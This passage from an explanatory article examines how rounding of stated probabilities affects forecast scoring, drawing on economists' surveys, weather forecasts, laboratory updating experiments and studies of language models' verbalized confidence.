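Besides a market price, the signal could be the average forecast of other people, the base rate for similar events or a relevant poll. A weak signal makes the test less sensitive, so similar frequencies in the two groups don't prove that all the events were equally likely.

### Where the cost appears in the Brier score

The *Murphy decomposition* divides the Brier score into calibration, resolution and a third component called *uncertainty*, which depends only on how often the events happen overall. MacKay gives a short proof of the formula. Let $f$ be the overall frequency of events. For each stated probability $q_k$, let $n_k$ be the number of forecasts and $f_k$ the share of those events that happened. Then

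$$\text{Brier score} = \underbrace{f(1-f)}_{\text{uncertainty}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(f_k-f)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(q_k-f_k)^2}_{\text{calibration error}}$$

The table applies it to the 60 forecasts at 75 percent and to the forecasts that would have matched the frequencies in the two halves.

| Component | 75 percent for every event | 50 percent and 93 percent |
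|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 0.203 | 0.203 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.047 |
| Calibration error | 0.001 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.204 | 0.156 |

A group of identical forecasts has no resolution, so nearly all of its score appears as uncertainty. The name is misleading here, because someone who used the market price could have removed almost a quarter of it. The decomposition can't show this without the market price, because it groups events only by the stated forecast, which was the same for all of them.

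Adjusting the forecaster's numbers afterwards would not help much. An analyst who notices that events given 75% happened 72% of the time can relabel every 75 as 72, but this improves the score by only 0.001, because the new label still has to cover all 60 events. Foster and Hart show that the lowest Brier score any relabelling of the stated numbers can reach is their *refinement score*, which equals uncertainty minus resolution.

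The decomposition is also unreliable for values that a forecaster rarely uses. In the example record, 50 forecasts are scattered over 80 possible values, so many values occur only once. If the forecaster said 62 percent once and the event happened, the observed frequency for 62 is 100 percent. The formula then records a large calibration error but also adds to the resolution score, as if the forecaster had identified an event that was certain to happen. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* lists the need for rounded forecasts as one of the method's limitations. Pooling nearby values gives more stable frequencies, but it also coarsens the data, and the formula is exact only if all forecasts in a pool have the same value.

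The uncertainty component can be much larger than the effects of clustering, which is another reason to compare forecasters on the same questions. If only 5 percent of events happen, stating that base rate every time gives a Brier score of just 0.0475. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), which applies the decomposition to language models' forecasts, warns that a low score alone does not show how much information a model has extracted from a question. Dividing by the score of a base-rate forecast doesn't fully solve the problem. MacKay points out that the division also rescales the penalty for mistakes, and concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores from tournaments whose events happened at different rates.

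## What the records of professional forecasters show

Professional forecasters often answer the same questions for years, so their records are long enough for some of these tests. One of the longest records in economics comes from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, which began in 1968 and is now run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. Every quarter, economists in the survey give the probability that US output will fall in the current quarter, and a separate probability for each of the next four.

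Clements (2021), in *Rounding behaviour of professional macro-forecasters*, analysed the answers given from 1981 to 2019 by the 127 forecasters who had taken part at least 12 times. Together they gave about 5,000 answers for each of the five quarters. Most of the answers are low because falls in output are rare.

| Stated probability (percent) | Current quarter | Four quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|
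| 0 | 21.2% | 5.7% |
| 5 | 16.8% | 11.8% |
| 10 | 14.4% | 17.9% |
| 15 | 5.4% | 11.2% |
| 20 | 6.1% | 15.6% |
| 50 | 2.3% | 2.2% |
| All multiples of five | 85.2% | 88.4% |
| All multiples of ten | 55.5% | 52.2% |

The forecasters show little sign of using 50 in a special way. In the current quarter, 2.7 percent of their answers were 40 and 0.9 percent were 60, and 50 was only slightly more common than expected from those shares.

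The same economists hardly rounded their forecasts of inflation and unemployment. Of the forecasts they gave to one decimal place, 22 to 25 percent were multiples of half a percentage point, compared with the 20 percent expected by chance. How much a person rounds on one kind of question is therefore a poor guide to how much they round on another.

### Whether forecasters who round do worse

Clements first compared the forecasters with one another. People who had forecast through the 2008 financial crisis faced harder questions than people who had not, so he divided each squared error by the average squared error of everyone in the same survey. He then ranked the forecasters twice, by how often they rounded and by their average relative score, and calculated the rank correlation:

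$$r = 1 - \frac{6R}{N(N^2-1)}$$

$N$ is the number of forecasters and $R$ is the sum of the squared differences between each person's two ranks. $r$ is 1 if the two orders are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. A positive value here means forecasters who rounded more had worse scores.

| Rounding to | Quarter | Zero counts as rounded | Zero does not count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tens | Current | −0.07 | 0.60 |
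| Tens | Four ahead | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| Fives | Current | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| Fives | Four ahead | 0.12 | 0.32 |

With 127 forecasters, a correlation must be above about 0.18 to be significant at the 5 percent level. All four correlations in the last column are well above that, and none of the others reach it. The conclusion therefore depends almost entirely on how the analyst treats an answer of 0.

The second step compared each forecaster's rounded answers with that forecaster's other answers, to remove lasting differences in skill between people. For the 36 forecasters with at least 40 answers, Clements regressed the relative score on whether the answer was a multiple of ten other than 0. Rounded answers scored significantly worse for 22 of the 36 in forecasts of the current quarter and for 10 in forecasts four quarters ahead. Chance would produce about two such results. For the current quarter,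 rounding raised the relative score by 0.94 on average, nearly as much as the panel's average score. When Clements counted zeros as rounded, the number of significant results for the current quarter fell by more than half.

A forecaster who answers 0 may have rounded down from, say, 3 percent, or may firmly believe that output will not fall. Clements favours the second reading because the zeros usually turned out to be right. This is a reasonable argument against calling them rounded, but it creates a problem with the comparison.

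If zeros are not counted as rounded answers, they join the unrounded group, where they score perfectly whenever output doesn't fall. The rounded answers are then all 10 percent or higher, while about 58 percent of the unrounded answers for the current quarter are 0 or 5. When output doesn't fall, lower probabilities score better, whether or not anyone has rounded. Four quarters ahead, only about a third of the unrounded answers are 0 or 5, which may be partly why the relationship is weaker there. Clements's explanation is that beliefs about a distant quarter are vague anyway, so rounding them loses less. A fairer test would compare multiples of ten with other answers of about the same size, such as 20 with 18 and 22.

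### Rounding as a marker of weak forecasts

Even if rounding and worse scores are related, rounding may not be the cause. As a third step, Clements tested whether rounding could worsen scores enough to explain the difference.

He began by constructing an unrounded probability for each answer from the forecaster's own prediction of output growth. If $w$ is that prediction, the constructed probability is an average of the probabilities $p_i$ that panel members had stated in earlier surveys, with most weight on those whose growth predictions $w_i$ were close to $w$:

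$$\hat{p}(w) = \frac{\sum_i k\left(\frac{w_i-w}{b}\right)p_i}{\sum_i k\left(\frac{w_i-w}{b}\right)}$$

The function $k$ gives less weight to more distant predictions, and $b$ sets how quickly the weight falls. The method uses only information that was available at the time. For the current quarter, the constructed probabilities had better Brier scores than the stated ones for 27 of the 36 forecasters, and the scores were more than 10 percent better for 16 of them.

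This might mean that rounding had thrown away useful detail. But the averaging also removes individual mistakes, and the forecasters may not have made full use of their own growth predictions. To measure the cost of rounding alone, Clements simulated 100 forecasters who each saw a noisy signal of output growth and correctly worked out the chance of a fall. He then rounded their answers to multiples of ten under three rules:

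- every answer had a 40 percent chance of being rounded
- the chance of rounding equalled the probability of a fall, so that forecasters rounded more when a recession looked likely
- forecasters with noisier signals rounded more often

Rounding worsened the average Brier score by 0.1 to 0.5 percent under all three rules. The formula for the effect of rounding gives a similar result. Rounding to tens adds an average of 0.00083 to the score, so rounding 40 percent of answers adds about 0.00033. This is 0.3 percent of 0.114, the score of the unrounded forecasts in one version of the simulation, where the simulated loss was also 0.3 percent. An improvement of 10 percent is at least twenty times too large for such rounding to explain.

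Much coarser rounding could explain it, since rounding everything to the nearest 50 would cause a loss of about 0.02. However, *Rounding of probability forecasts* (Clements, 2008) found that virtually all of the 73 regular forecasters in an earlier part of the same record had given at least one finer answer. They could still have rounded that coarsely sometimes, but not always.

The earlier paper also contains evidence that the forecasters' answers were inconsistent. In the last quarter of each year, a forecaster's probabilities for different ranges of annual growth limit the probability they can consistently give to a fall in output that quarter. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10 percent chance to growth of 3 to 4 percent, 50 percent to growth of 4 to 5 and 40 percent to growth of 5 to 6, and that output will have fallen in the last quarter if annual growth is below 4.2 percent. The chance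 of a fall must then be between 10 and 60 percent, depending on how the middle 50 percent divides at 4.2. More than a third of the stated probabilities of a fall were below the lower limit. Clements later found that allowing for rounding reduced these inconsistencies but did not remove them.

Rounding can therefore be a sign of a weaker forecaster without causing the weakness. In one version of the simulation that gave some forecasters noisier signals, differences in the signals alone produced Brier scores from 0.114 for the best forecaster to 0.151 for the worst, a gap of about a third. The worst-informed forecasters also rounded most often, so rounding would predict bad scores. But rounding added only about 0.2 percent to the average score, so telling these forecasters to use whole percentages would barely help them.

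Correcting for rounding can make a good forecaster's probabilities less accurate. When Clements replaced simulated rounded answers with averages based on growth predictions, most answers moved closer to the true probabilities. But the squared error roughly quadrupled for the forecaster with the best signal, because the average discarded information that only this forecaster had.

### Whether rounding signals uncertainty

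Rounding could also be a sign of uncertainty, as Binder's mixture model of inflation forecasts assumes. Economists can check this when forecasters give a whole probability distribution, because its spread measures the forecasters' stated uncertainty.

Glas and Hartmann (2022), in *Uncertainty measures from partially rounded probabilistic forecast surveys*, used the US survey and a similar one by the European Central Bank. Participants divided 100 percent among ranges of future inflation, output growth or unemployment. If $p_k$ is the probability of range $k$, $m_k$ is its midpoint and $\mu$ is the mean of the distribution, the variance is

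$$\sigma^2 = \sum_k p_k (m_k-\mu)^2$$

Glas and Hartmann called a distribution rounded if most of its probabilities were multiples of five, and 74 to 79 percent of the distributions met that definition. Dovern and Glas found the opposite result among German households, and Clements's results agree with neither study.

| Study | Forecasts | Measure of uncertainty | Uncertainty of those who round |
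|---|---|---|---|
| Clements | US economists' chance of a fall in output, 1981–2019 | Variance of the person's distribution for output growth | No clear difference |
| Glas and Hartmann | Professionals' distributions, US and euro area, 1999–2017 | Variance of the same distribution | About half the variance |
| Dovern and Glas | German households' distributions for inflation, July 2024 | Standard deviation of the same distribution | Higher |

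The professionals' rounded distributions were narrower than the others, covering about four ranges on average instead of about eight. But the forecasters who rounded made errors about as large as everyone else's, so they were overconfident, especially at horizons of more than a year.

Rounding itself explains little of the difference. When Glas and Hartmann rounded the unrounded distributions to multiples of five, the average variance fell by only 7 to 11 percent. They suggest that people who round rely on judgment and the others on formal models. In a special survey in 2008, 79 percent of the European participants said their probabilities came from judgment, which matches the share who rounded. The individual replies are not public, so nobody outside the bank can check whether the people who relied on judgment were the ones who rounded.

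Variance is also an imperfect measure of uncertainty. In 2014 the US survey roughly halved the width of its inflation ranges. Participants could have used twice as many ranges to describe the same beliefs, but the average number they used rose only from four to five, and their stated uncertainty fell sharply. Some probably had a habit of filling in about the same number of ranges.

Clements's result again depends on whether zeros count as rounded. If they do, forecasters who more often rounded to tens were less uncertain, with a rank correlation of −0.25 for the current quarter. This is as expected, since people who are sure that output will not fall say 0. Without the zeros, the correlation is 0.08, which is not significant. For rounding to fives it is 0.19, a weak sign that uncertain forecasters round more. Clements also checked whether individual forecasters rounded more in quarters when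 their own distributions were wider. He found a significant relationship for only a handful, about as many as chance would produce. When he fitted Binder's mixture, he found a wider spread among rounded answers, but that is a spread across forecasters and dates rather than one person's uncertainty.

More rounding of forecasts for distant quarters may be another sign of uncertainty. Clements reports that nonzero multiples of five rise from 64 percent of all answers for the current quarter to 83 percent for four quarters ahead, partly because forecasters give far fewer zeros at the longer horizon. Among nonzero answers, the share rises only from 81 to 88 percent. The share of unrounded distributions in Glas and Hartmann's data was also fairly stable as the date of the outcome approached.

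Among households, the relationship was clearer. The average standard deviation was 1.64 percentage points, and people whose single best guess for inflation was a multiple of five had a standard deviation 0.92 points higher than others. Dovern and Glas also found more uncertainty among people who rounded more of their probabilities, after adjusting for the number of ranges each person used. Glas and Hartmann did not adjust for this number, which was the main difference between their two groups, so the two studies' results on rounded probabilities are not directly comparable.

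In the European survey of professional forecasters, rounding a best guess was almost uncorrelated with rounding a probability distribution, so the two kinds of rounding identify different people. Households that rounded because they were unfamiliar with probability had above-average uncertainty, while those that said the round numbers were their real expectations had below-average uncertainty.

### Rain forecasts

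Weather forecasters have much longer records than economists and learn the outcomes within days. Bickel and Kim compared 169,163 of The Weather Channel's rain forecasts for 42 US cities in 2004–2006 with what happened. The table shows how often the channel used each probability.

| Chance of rain (percent) | Same day | Two days ahead | Eight days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,316 | 2,285 | 3,395 |
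| 10 | 2,469 | 2,989 | 3,271 |
| 20 | 4,930 | 5,435 | 2,907 |
| 30 | 2,065 | 3,366 | 1,810 |
| 40 | 799 | 900 | 1,255 |
| 50 | 909 | 457 | 95 |
| 60 | 602 | 936 | 4,082 |
| 70 or more | 1,248 | 793 | 0 |

The channel gave a 20 percent chance of rain too often in its same-day forecasts. Rain followed only 5.5 percent of these 4,930 forecasts. If the true chance had been 20 percent and the forecasts independent, that figure would almost always have been between 18.5 and 21.5 percent. Rain in neighbouring cities is related, so the real range is wider, but not nearly wide enough to include 5.5 percent. Same-day forecasts of 0, 10, 30 and 100 percent were also poorly calibrated, while those from 40 to 90 percent were reliable.

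This error of saying 20 percent when the chance is 5.5 percent adds 0.145², or about 0.021, to the expected Brier score, which is 25 times the average increase from rounding to the nearest ten percent.

The channel's editing software was probably the cause. Meteorologists changed the probabilities indirectly, by editing a description, for instance from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder". A program then changed the underlying numbers as little as possible to fit the new words. Any chance of rain up to 29 percent counted as dry. Bickel and Kim suggest that the program treated all probabilities in that range as nearly equivalent, which may also explain why 10 percent was less common than 0 or 20 in forecasts for the same day and the next.

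The channel's record is not good evidence for the popular explanation that forecasters overstate the chance of rain because audiences punish surprises. Gizmodo's *Why Do We Force Weather Forecasters to Lie to Us?* blames the public for this "wet bias". The channel's average same-day forecast was 5.2 percentage points too high, but so was its average forecast for eight days ahead, which meteorologists rarely changed. Pressure on the meteorologists can't explain the bias in the eight-day forecasts, although the people who built the computer system may have had the same incentive.

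The eight-day forecasts had the same computer-generated cluster at 60 percent as the nine-day ones, and almost none were at 50 percent. Their Brier scores were 12 percent higher (worse) than if the channel had stated the overall frequency of rain every time. Some of the clustering remained after human editing, and in the two-day forecasts 60 percent was still twice as common as 50 percent.

In a later study of nearly 13 million forecasts from three providers, Bickel and colleagues confirmed that forecasters avoid stating 50%. They also found that the one-percentage-point steps in CustomWeather's forecasts contained information. But CustomWeather's forecasts for seven or more days ahead were worse than always stating the overall frequency of rain, so fine steps do not guarantee skill.

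The National Weather Service did not display chances of 0 percent, and usually not 10, and the researchers treated every blank as 0. On that basis, the service's three-day forecasts for the warm season averaged 15.8 percent, although rain fell 21.9 percent of the time. Some of the blanks were presumably 10s, so part of the apparent bias may come from how the forecasts were displayed.

### When forecasters choose whether to round

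The weather records give fairly good evidence about causes because the researchers knew the rules that produced the numbers. Economists answering a survey, by contrast, choose when to round, and may do so in the quarters when they would have forecast badly anyway.

Suppose an economist runs a careful model in half of all quarters, states figures such as 7 or 12 percent, and has an average Brier score of 0.08. In the other quarters the economist is too busy, guesses 10 or 20 percent, and averages 0.12. A regression on these forecasts would show that scores are 50 percent worse when the economist rounds. Yet rounding to tens accounts for only about 0.0008 of the 0.04 difference, and the economist would do no better in the busy quarters by guessing 11 or 19 percent instead.

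Forecasters' choice of when to round can also hide a real loss of accuracy. If they round only when they have nothing more precise to say, rounding loses little accuracy. A rule that made them round every answer could reduce accuracy much more.

Comparing a person's rounded and unrounded forecasts controls for lasting differences in skill, but not for changes in effort, information or method. In the professional surveys, the forecasts may not come from the same person, because an institution can keep its identification number when its staff change. Glas and Hartmann still found a link between rounding and narrow distributions when they made this comparison, so differences between institutions do not fully explain it. However, an institution's switch from judgment to a model would also produce this link.

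Researchers cannot tell from a record of rounded answers what a forecaster who said 20 would have said if pressed for a finer number. They also cannot tell whether uncertainty made the forecaster round, although Dovern and Glas cite a laboratory experiment in which it did. Answering either question requires an experiment in which the researcher assigns the scale or the amount of information each forecaster gets.

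## Experiments that change the scale or the evidence

A researcher can change only the evidence or only the scale, then check whether the stated probability changes as a belief would. A forecaster who believes an event is 75 percent likely should give a higher probability after seeing evidence for it and a lower one after seeing evidence against it. If the scale changes from 100 points to 20, an answer of 75 should become 15. If the answer stays the same when the evidence changes, or doesn't convert when the scale changes, part of it comes from the forecaster's way of answering.

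### Harder tasks and round answers

Ruud, Schunk and Winter (2013), in *Uncertainty causes rounding*, varied people's uncertainty by changing the difficulty of a colour-detection task. Harder versions widened the spread of people's beliefs about the answer and led to more rounding. Because the researchers set the difficulty, the result can't come from weak forecasters choosing to round, an explanation that remained possible for the records of professional economists.

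But a harder task also takes more effort. McMahon, Petersen and Rholes (2023), in a preliminary draft titled *Dissecting Heaping in Response Data*, use two examples to separate effort from uncertainty. The number of seconds in a year is certain but tedious to work out, so people may say 30 million instead of 31,536,000. Next month's average petrol price requires no arithmetic, but nobody knows it yet.

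McMahon and colleagues used experiments in which 584 people forecast inflation in a simulated economy and gave a range around each forecast. Participants earned nothing for a range that missed the true figure, and otherwise earned more the narrower the range was. The table shows 17,328 forecasts for the next period, in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

| Forecast | Share of forecasts | Average uncertainty (basis points) |
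|---|---|---|
| Not a multiple of 10 | 51.8% | 19.7 |
| Multiple of 10, but not of 20 or 50 | 17.2% | 23.1 |
| Multiple of 20, but not of 50 | 15.9% | 27.2 |
| Multiple of 50 | 15.1% | 31.4 |

Multiples of ten made up 48 percent of the forecasts, compared with about 10 percent expected by chance, and the rounder forecasts came with wider ranges. This is only a correlation, because McMahon and colleagues could not assign participants a level of uncertainty, but they did assign what participants saw. People who saw the central bank's forecast as a single number rounded less than people who saw no forecast, even after the researchers adjusted for participants' own uncertainty. They conclude that a simpler task reduces rounding. However, some participants may have just copied the bank's number, which would make their forecasts look more precise even if their beliefs were not.

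A 2017 experiment by Khaw and colleagues is evidence against the idea that people round only to save effort. According to McMahon and colleagues, participants had to give the probability of an event with two possible outcomes, and they preferred round numbers even when giving them took extra effort.

### How rounding hides a response to evidence

A forecaster who rounds may also seem to ignore news. Suppose someone starts at 50 percent and sees a series of signals, each twice as likely if the event will happen as if it won't. The table compares the correct probability with what a forecaster who rounds to the nearest 10 percent would say.

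| Signals seen | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct belief (percent) | 50 | 66.7 | 80 | 88.9 | 94.1 | 97.0 |
| Rounded to tens | 50 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 90 | 100 |

The fourth signal seems to have no effect, although the belief has risen by five points. The fifth takes the forecaster to certainty.

Bland and Rosokha (2024), in *Rounding the (Non)Bayesian Curve*, measured how much this matters. Economists usually describe a person's updating with an equation in log-odds:

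$$\ell_t = \delta\,\ell_{t-1} + \beta\,\lambda_t$$

Here $\ell_{t-1}$ and $\ell_t$ are the log-odds before and after the signal, and $\lambda_t$ is the logarithm of the signal's *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the signal if the event will happen divided by its probability if the event won't. Bayes' rule, the correct rule for updating, sets both $\delta$ and $\beta$ to 1. A $\beta$ below 1 means the person gives too little weight to new evidence, and a $\delta$ below 1 means they give too little weight to their earlier beliefs.

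Bland and Rosokha simulated people who followed Bayes' rule perfectly and rounded only to whole percentages. With strong signals and nine answers per person, the standard regression gave an average $\beta$ of 0.29 and an average $\delta$ of 0.45. Rounding alone produced these apparent departures from Bayes' rule, because strong signals soon push beliefs close to 0 or 100 percent, where rounding to a whole percentage erases large differences in log-odds.

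Bland and Rosokha then gave 139 students 12 scenarios each. A computer drew balls from an urn, and the students stated a probability four times per scenario. The standard regression gave a $\beta$ of 0.47, which suggests that the students gave new evidence less than half its proper weight. Bland and Rosokha also fitted a model that treats each answer as an interval of possible beliefs. It gave a $\beta$ of 0.92 and a $\delta$ of 1.05, both close to correct updating. These are averages, and the students differed a lot, with a standard deviation in $\beta$ of about 0.75.

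The choice of scenarios also affected the apparent result. Before analysing the students' answers, Bland and Rosokha used simulations to rank the scenarios by how much rounding would distort them. The same students had a $\beta$ of 0.38 in the scenarios with the lowest simulated estimates and 0.66 in those with the highest.

People in earlier experiments rounded just as much. Bland and Rosokha found that, in seven studies of updating, multiples of ten made up between 40 and 62 percent of answers, and other multiples of five about another 20 percent. These studies paid people under rules that reward accurate probabilities, but rounding to tens worsens the expected score so little that people had little reason to stop. In 11 of 20 comparisons, people who nearly always gave multiples of ten had significantly lower estimates of $\beta$ or $\delta$ than people who rounded less, and no significant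 differences went the other way.

An analyst who suspects a habit because a forecaster's stated probabilities barely change after news should first work out how large a change rounding could hide.

### Language models on unusual scales

Researchers can ask a language model the same question many times and change only the confidence scale. The number a model writes when asked how sure it is is called its *verbalized confidence*. Dai and Wang asked six models for an answer and a whole-number confidence on three sets of questions: 1,000 from a test of general knowledge, 1,319 arithmetic problems and 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They told the models that the bottom of the scale meant no confidence and the top meant absolute certainty.

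The table shows the results on the usual scale from 0 to 100, where three values accounted for most of each model's answers.

| Model | Favourite value | Share of answers | Accuracy of those answers | Distinct values used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42% | 85% | 21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68% | 79% | 17 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 36% | 79% | 28 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 39% | 76% | 24 |
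| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51% | 83% | 19 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 56% | 71% | 15 |

Each model's accuracy at the value it gave most often was 10 to 29 percentage points below that value. Accuracy at the same value also varied with the type of question. When GPT-5.2 gave 95, it was right 89 percent of the time on general knowledge questions and 81 percent of the time on misconception questions.

Some of the published figures are suspiciously neat. For all six models, accuracy at the favourite value falls by exactly four points from general knowledge to arithmetic, and again from arithmetic to the misconceptions. Sampling error alone should move such figures by about two points. The entropies, from 0.95 to 1.88 bits against a maximum of 6.66, also look too low. Gemini gave its favourite value 68 percent of the time, the next two values 24 percent and everything else 8 percent, which alone implies more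 than 1.1 bits. The exact numbers need replication, but other studies have found the same heavy clustering.

Dai and Wang then used scales on which the familiar numbers have different meanings. The table shows the range across the six models.

| Scale | Multiples of five, as a share of the scale | Multiples of five, as a share of answers | Answers clearly outside the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 | 21% | 89–97% | 0% |
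| 0 to 97 | 20% | 85–94% | 0.4–1.2% |
| 0 to 73 | 20% | 71–83% | 2–6% |
| 3 to 38 | 19% | 58–68% | 9–21% |

Even on the scale from 3 to 38, multiples of five were about three times as common as chance would predict. A confidence of 95 percent corresponds to 36 on that scale, and there is no reason to prefer 35. This is good evidence that the models round to multiples of five regardless of the confidence those numbers represent. It is weaker evidence that they favor a particular number, because they mostly stopped using 90, 95 and 100 on the scale from 0 to 73, where those numbers are out of range.

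A scale from 60 to 100 had a different effect. On the ordinary scale, the middle 90 percent of GPT-5.2's answers covered about 12 points, or 12 percent of the range. On the new scale, they would have covered 12 percent of the range if the model had converted its answers correctly, and 31 percent if it had kept using the same numbers. They actually covered 7 percent, or about three points. All six models' answers bunched closer to the top, so the models were neither converting their answers correctly nor simply repeating their old numbers.

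### Why a scale from 0 to 20 did best

To compare scales, Dai and Wang used a measure from psychology called *meta-d′*, which shows how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The researcher picks a threshold, such as 90 percent of the scale, and finds the share of right answers above it, $H$, and the share of wrong answers above it, $F$. Then

$$\text{meta-}d' = \Phi^{-1}(H)-\Phi^{-1}(F)$$

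The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts each share to a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If confidence is above the threshold for 90 percent of a model's right answers and 40 percent of its wrong ones, meta-d′ is 1.28 + 0.25, or 1.53. If the shares are equal, meta-d′ is 0 and the confidence does not help tell right answers from wrong ones. Dividing meta-d′ by a measure of how well the model could have separated the answers gives an efficiency, which is 1 when the confidence uses all the available information.

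| Scale | Average meta-d′ | Average efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 1.34 | 0.70 |
| 0 to 10 | 1.45 | 0.77 |
| 0 to 20 | 1.59 | 0.82 |
| 0 to 50 | 1.49 | 0.77 |
| 0 to 100 | 1.51 | 0.76 |

The averages cover the six models and a smaller seventh, Llama 3 8B. All seven did best on the scale from 0 to 20. The advantage persisted when words were sampled more randomly from two of the models, and when the prompt told GPT-5.2 to act as a calibrated forecaster.

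Dai and Wang's explanation is that a scale with only six levels is too coarse to express real differences in confidence, while a long one gives a model more round numbers to choose from. A scale from 0 to 20 has 21 levels, and there are also 21 multiples of five from 0 to 100, so a model that only rounded to fives would lose nothing on the longer scale. If the shorter scale really helps, the models must be doing more than rounding to fives, and using those 21 levels less fully when they appear as 0, 5, 10 and so on.

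The models' internal probabilities fit this. A language model assigns a probability to every *token*, or piece of text, that it might write next. In two of the models, multiples of five accounted for 92 to 94 percent of the probability among the leading candidates on the scale from 0 to 100, but only 67 to 70 percent on the scale from 0 to 20. Dai and Wang attribute the clustering to how often numbers occur in the models' training text, citing a correlation above 0.9 between the probability on multiples of five and how often the models wrote them. But that correlation is almost guaranteed because the models wrote whichever token was most probable, so it doesn't show where the preference came from.

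The choice of threshold may also have affected the comparison. Dai and Wang used thresholds of 90 and 95 percent, the values where several models had their largest heaps. A small shift in a stated probability across one of these thresholds could change the score a lot, even if the underlying judgment barely changed.

These are also quiz answers rather than forecasts. A model that has just chosen an answer usually has reason to think it is right, so most of its confidence ratings should fall in the upper part of the scale. Forecasts of unlikely events belong near the bottom, where a scale from 0 to 20 has no value between 0 and 5 percent and so cannot express a risk of 1 percent.

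### Finer information beneath the number

A model that writes 95 may have come close to writing 85. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, used these near misses to calculate a finer confidence. They took the probability that the model gave to each possible tens digit and each possible units digit, and averaged over them:

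$$\text{confidence} = \sum_{d=0}^{9} 10d\,P(\text{tens}=d) + \sum_{d=0}^{9} d\,P(\text{units}=d)$$

Suppose a model writes 95. It assigned the tens digit an 80 percent chance of being 9 and a 20 percent chance of being 8, and the units digit a 90 percent chance of being 5 and a 10 percent chance of being 0. The formula gives 88 + 4.5, or 92.5. This is an approximation, because the probabilities for the units digit may depend on the tens digit.

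Merdjanovska and colleagues tested the method on four sets of texts that the model Qwen3-32B had to sort into categories. The model wrote at most 12 different confidence values on any set. On film reviews it wrote only eight different values, and more than half of its stated confidences were exactly 95. The calculated confidences took at least 630 different values on every set.

The number of values is weak evidence by itself, since random numbers would take hundreds of values too. The more important test is separating right answers from wrong ones, and the calculated numbers were only slightly better at this than the written ones. A standard measure is the *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It rose from 0.661 to 0.670. The two versions also ranked the answers similarly, with an average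 rank correlation of 0.89. The digit probabilities therefore contain some information that the written number loses, but the written number keeps most of it.

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, studied *activations*, the internal numbers that a model computes as it processes each token. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. In one experiment, they replaced the activations at the token just after an answer with activations from a different question. Replacing activations from a high-confidence question with those from a low-confidence question lowered the model's stated confidence, although the text of the question and answer stayed the same. Activations from another high-confidence question had no such effect.

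They also found that these activations explain variation in the stated confidence that the probabilities of the answer's own tokens do not. The stated confidence therefore reflects an assessment of the answer, not only a preference for familiar numbers. But the main experiments used verbal categories of confidence instead of numbers, so they provide little evidence about why a model would choose 95 over 93. A model could have a fairly detailed internal assessment and still report it using only a few habitual numbers.

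### Whether confidence survives a change of format

If a stated number expresses a stable belief, other ways of asking should put the questions in roughly the same order. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested this on five small models from the Qwen2.5 family. They used 15,000 pairs of a model and a question, and asked for confidence in three ways:

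- a whole number from 0 to 100
- one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea"
- a choice between answering and passing, with 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass

Before collecting the data, Ghosh and colleagues decided that a rank correlation of at least 0.60 between each pair of formats would count as stability. The correlations were 0.126 between numbers and labels, −0.069 between numbers and passing, and 0.247 between labels and passing.

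Under the passing rule, a model that gives its answer a probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of $p - 2(1-p)$, or $3p-2$, if it answers. It should answer whenever $p$ is above two-thirds. The models stated a confidence of 90 or more in 13,121 of the 15,000 cases. They should have answered all of these, but they passed on 26.8 percent of them. Either the stated confidences were too high or the models didn't follow the scoring rule.

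The low correlations are hard to interpret because 87 percent of the numbers are 90 or more, which leaves little variation to correlate with anything, and a choice between two options limits the correlation further. The number was a poor guide to the model's other answers, but we can't tell from this result how much of the problem came from heaping. All five models are small, with at most 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and larger models may be more consistent.

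### Whether the number moves with the evidence

Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, changed the evidence and kept the format fixed. Each item described an everyday scene and asked how likely some statement about it was. A model answered once with no further information, once after a sentence that people had labelled as making the statement more likely, and once after a sentence with the opposite label. Each answer came from a separate conversation, so the model could not see what it had said before. If $p_0$ is the first answer and $p_S$ and $p_W$ are the answers after the strengthening and weakening sentences, the average movement in the right direction is

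$$s = \frac{(p_S-p_0)+(p_0-p_W)}{2} = \frac{p_S-p_W}{2}$$

Jhang tested 15 configurations, from small open models to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. All of them changed their answers in the right direction, by an average of 16.1 to 28.9 points. A single sentence therefore produced a gap of 32 to 58 points between the two later answers, whereas a model that always gave the same number would show no gap.

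The result doesn't rule out habitual values or a comfort zone. A model that jumps between 20, 75 and 95 would pass the test, and so would one that moves from 40 to 65 when the evidence supports 95. The labels give only the direction an answer should move, so Jhang makes no claim about whether the models moved far enough. The urn experiment can check this, because Bayes' rule gives the right size for every update.

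Jhang also changed the source of the new sentence. In 13 of the 15 configurations, the answers moved 2.0 to 8.9 points less after "Someone said that" than after "Here is something else you learned". It is reasonable to give hearsay less weight, but in some configurations the hearsay wording also made answers move in the wrong direction more often.

Another variation was to ask for five estimates with weights and take their weighted average. The share of answers at 5 percent or below, or at 95 or above, fell by 6.5 to 39.1 percentage points. Averaging alone would cause some of this drop, because an average is extreme only if nearly all the estimates are. In most configurations, this method also made the answers respond less to the evidence, by up to 13.7 points. Asking for several estimates may therefore reduce clustering at 95 without necessarily improving the forecasts.

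### Telling a model to avoid round numbers

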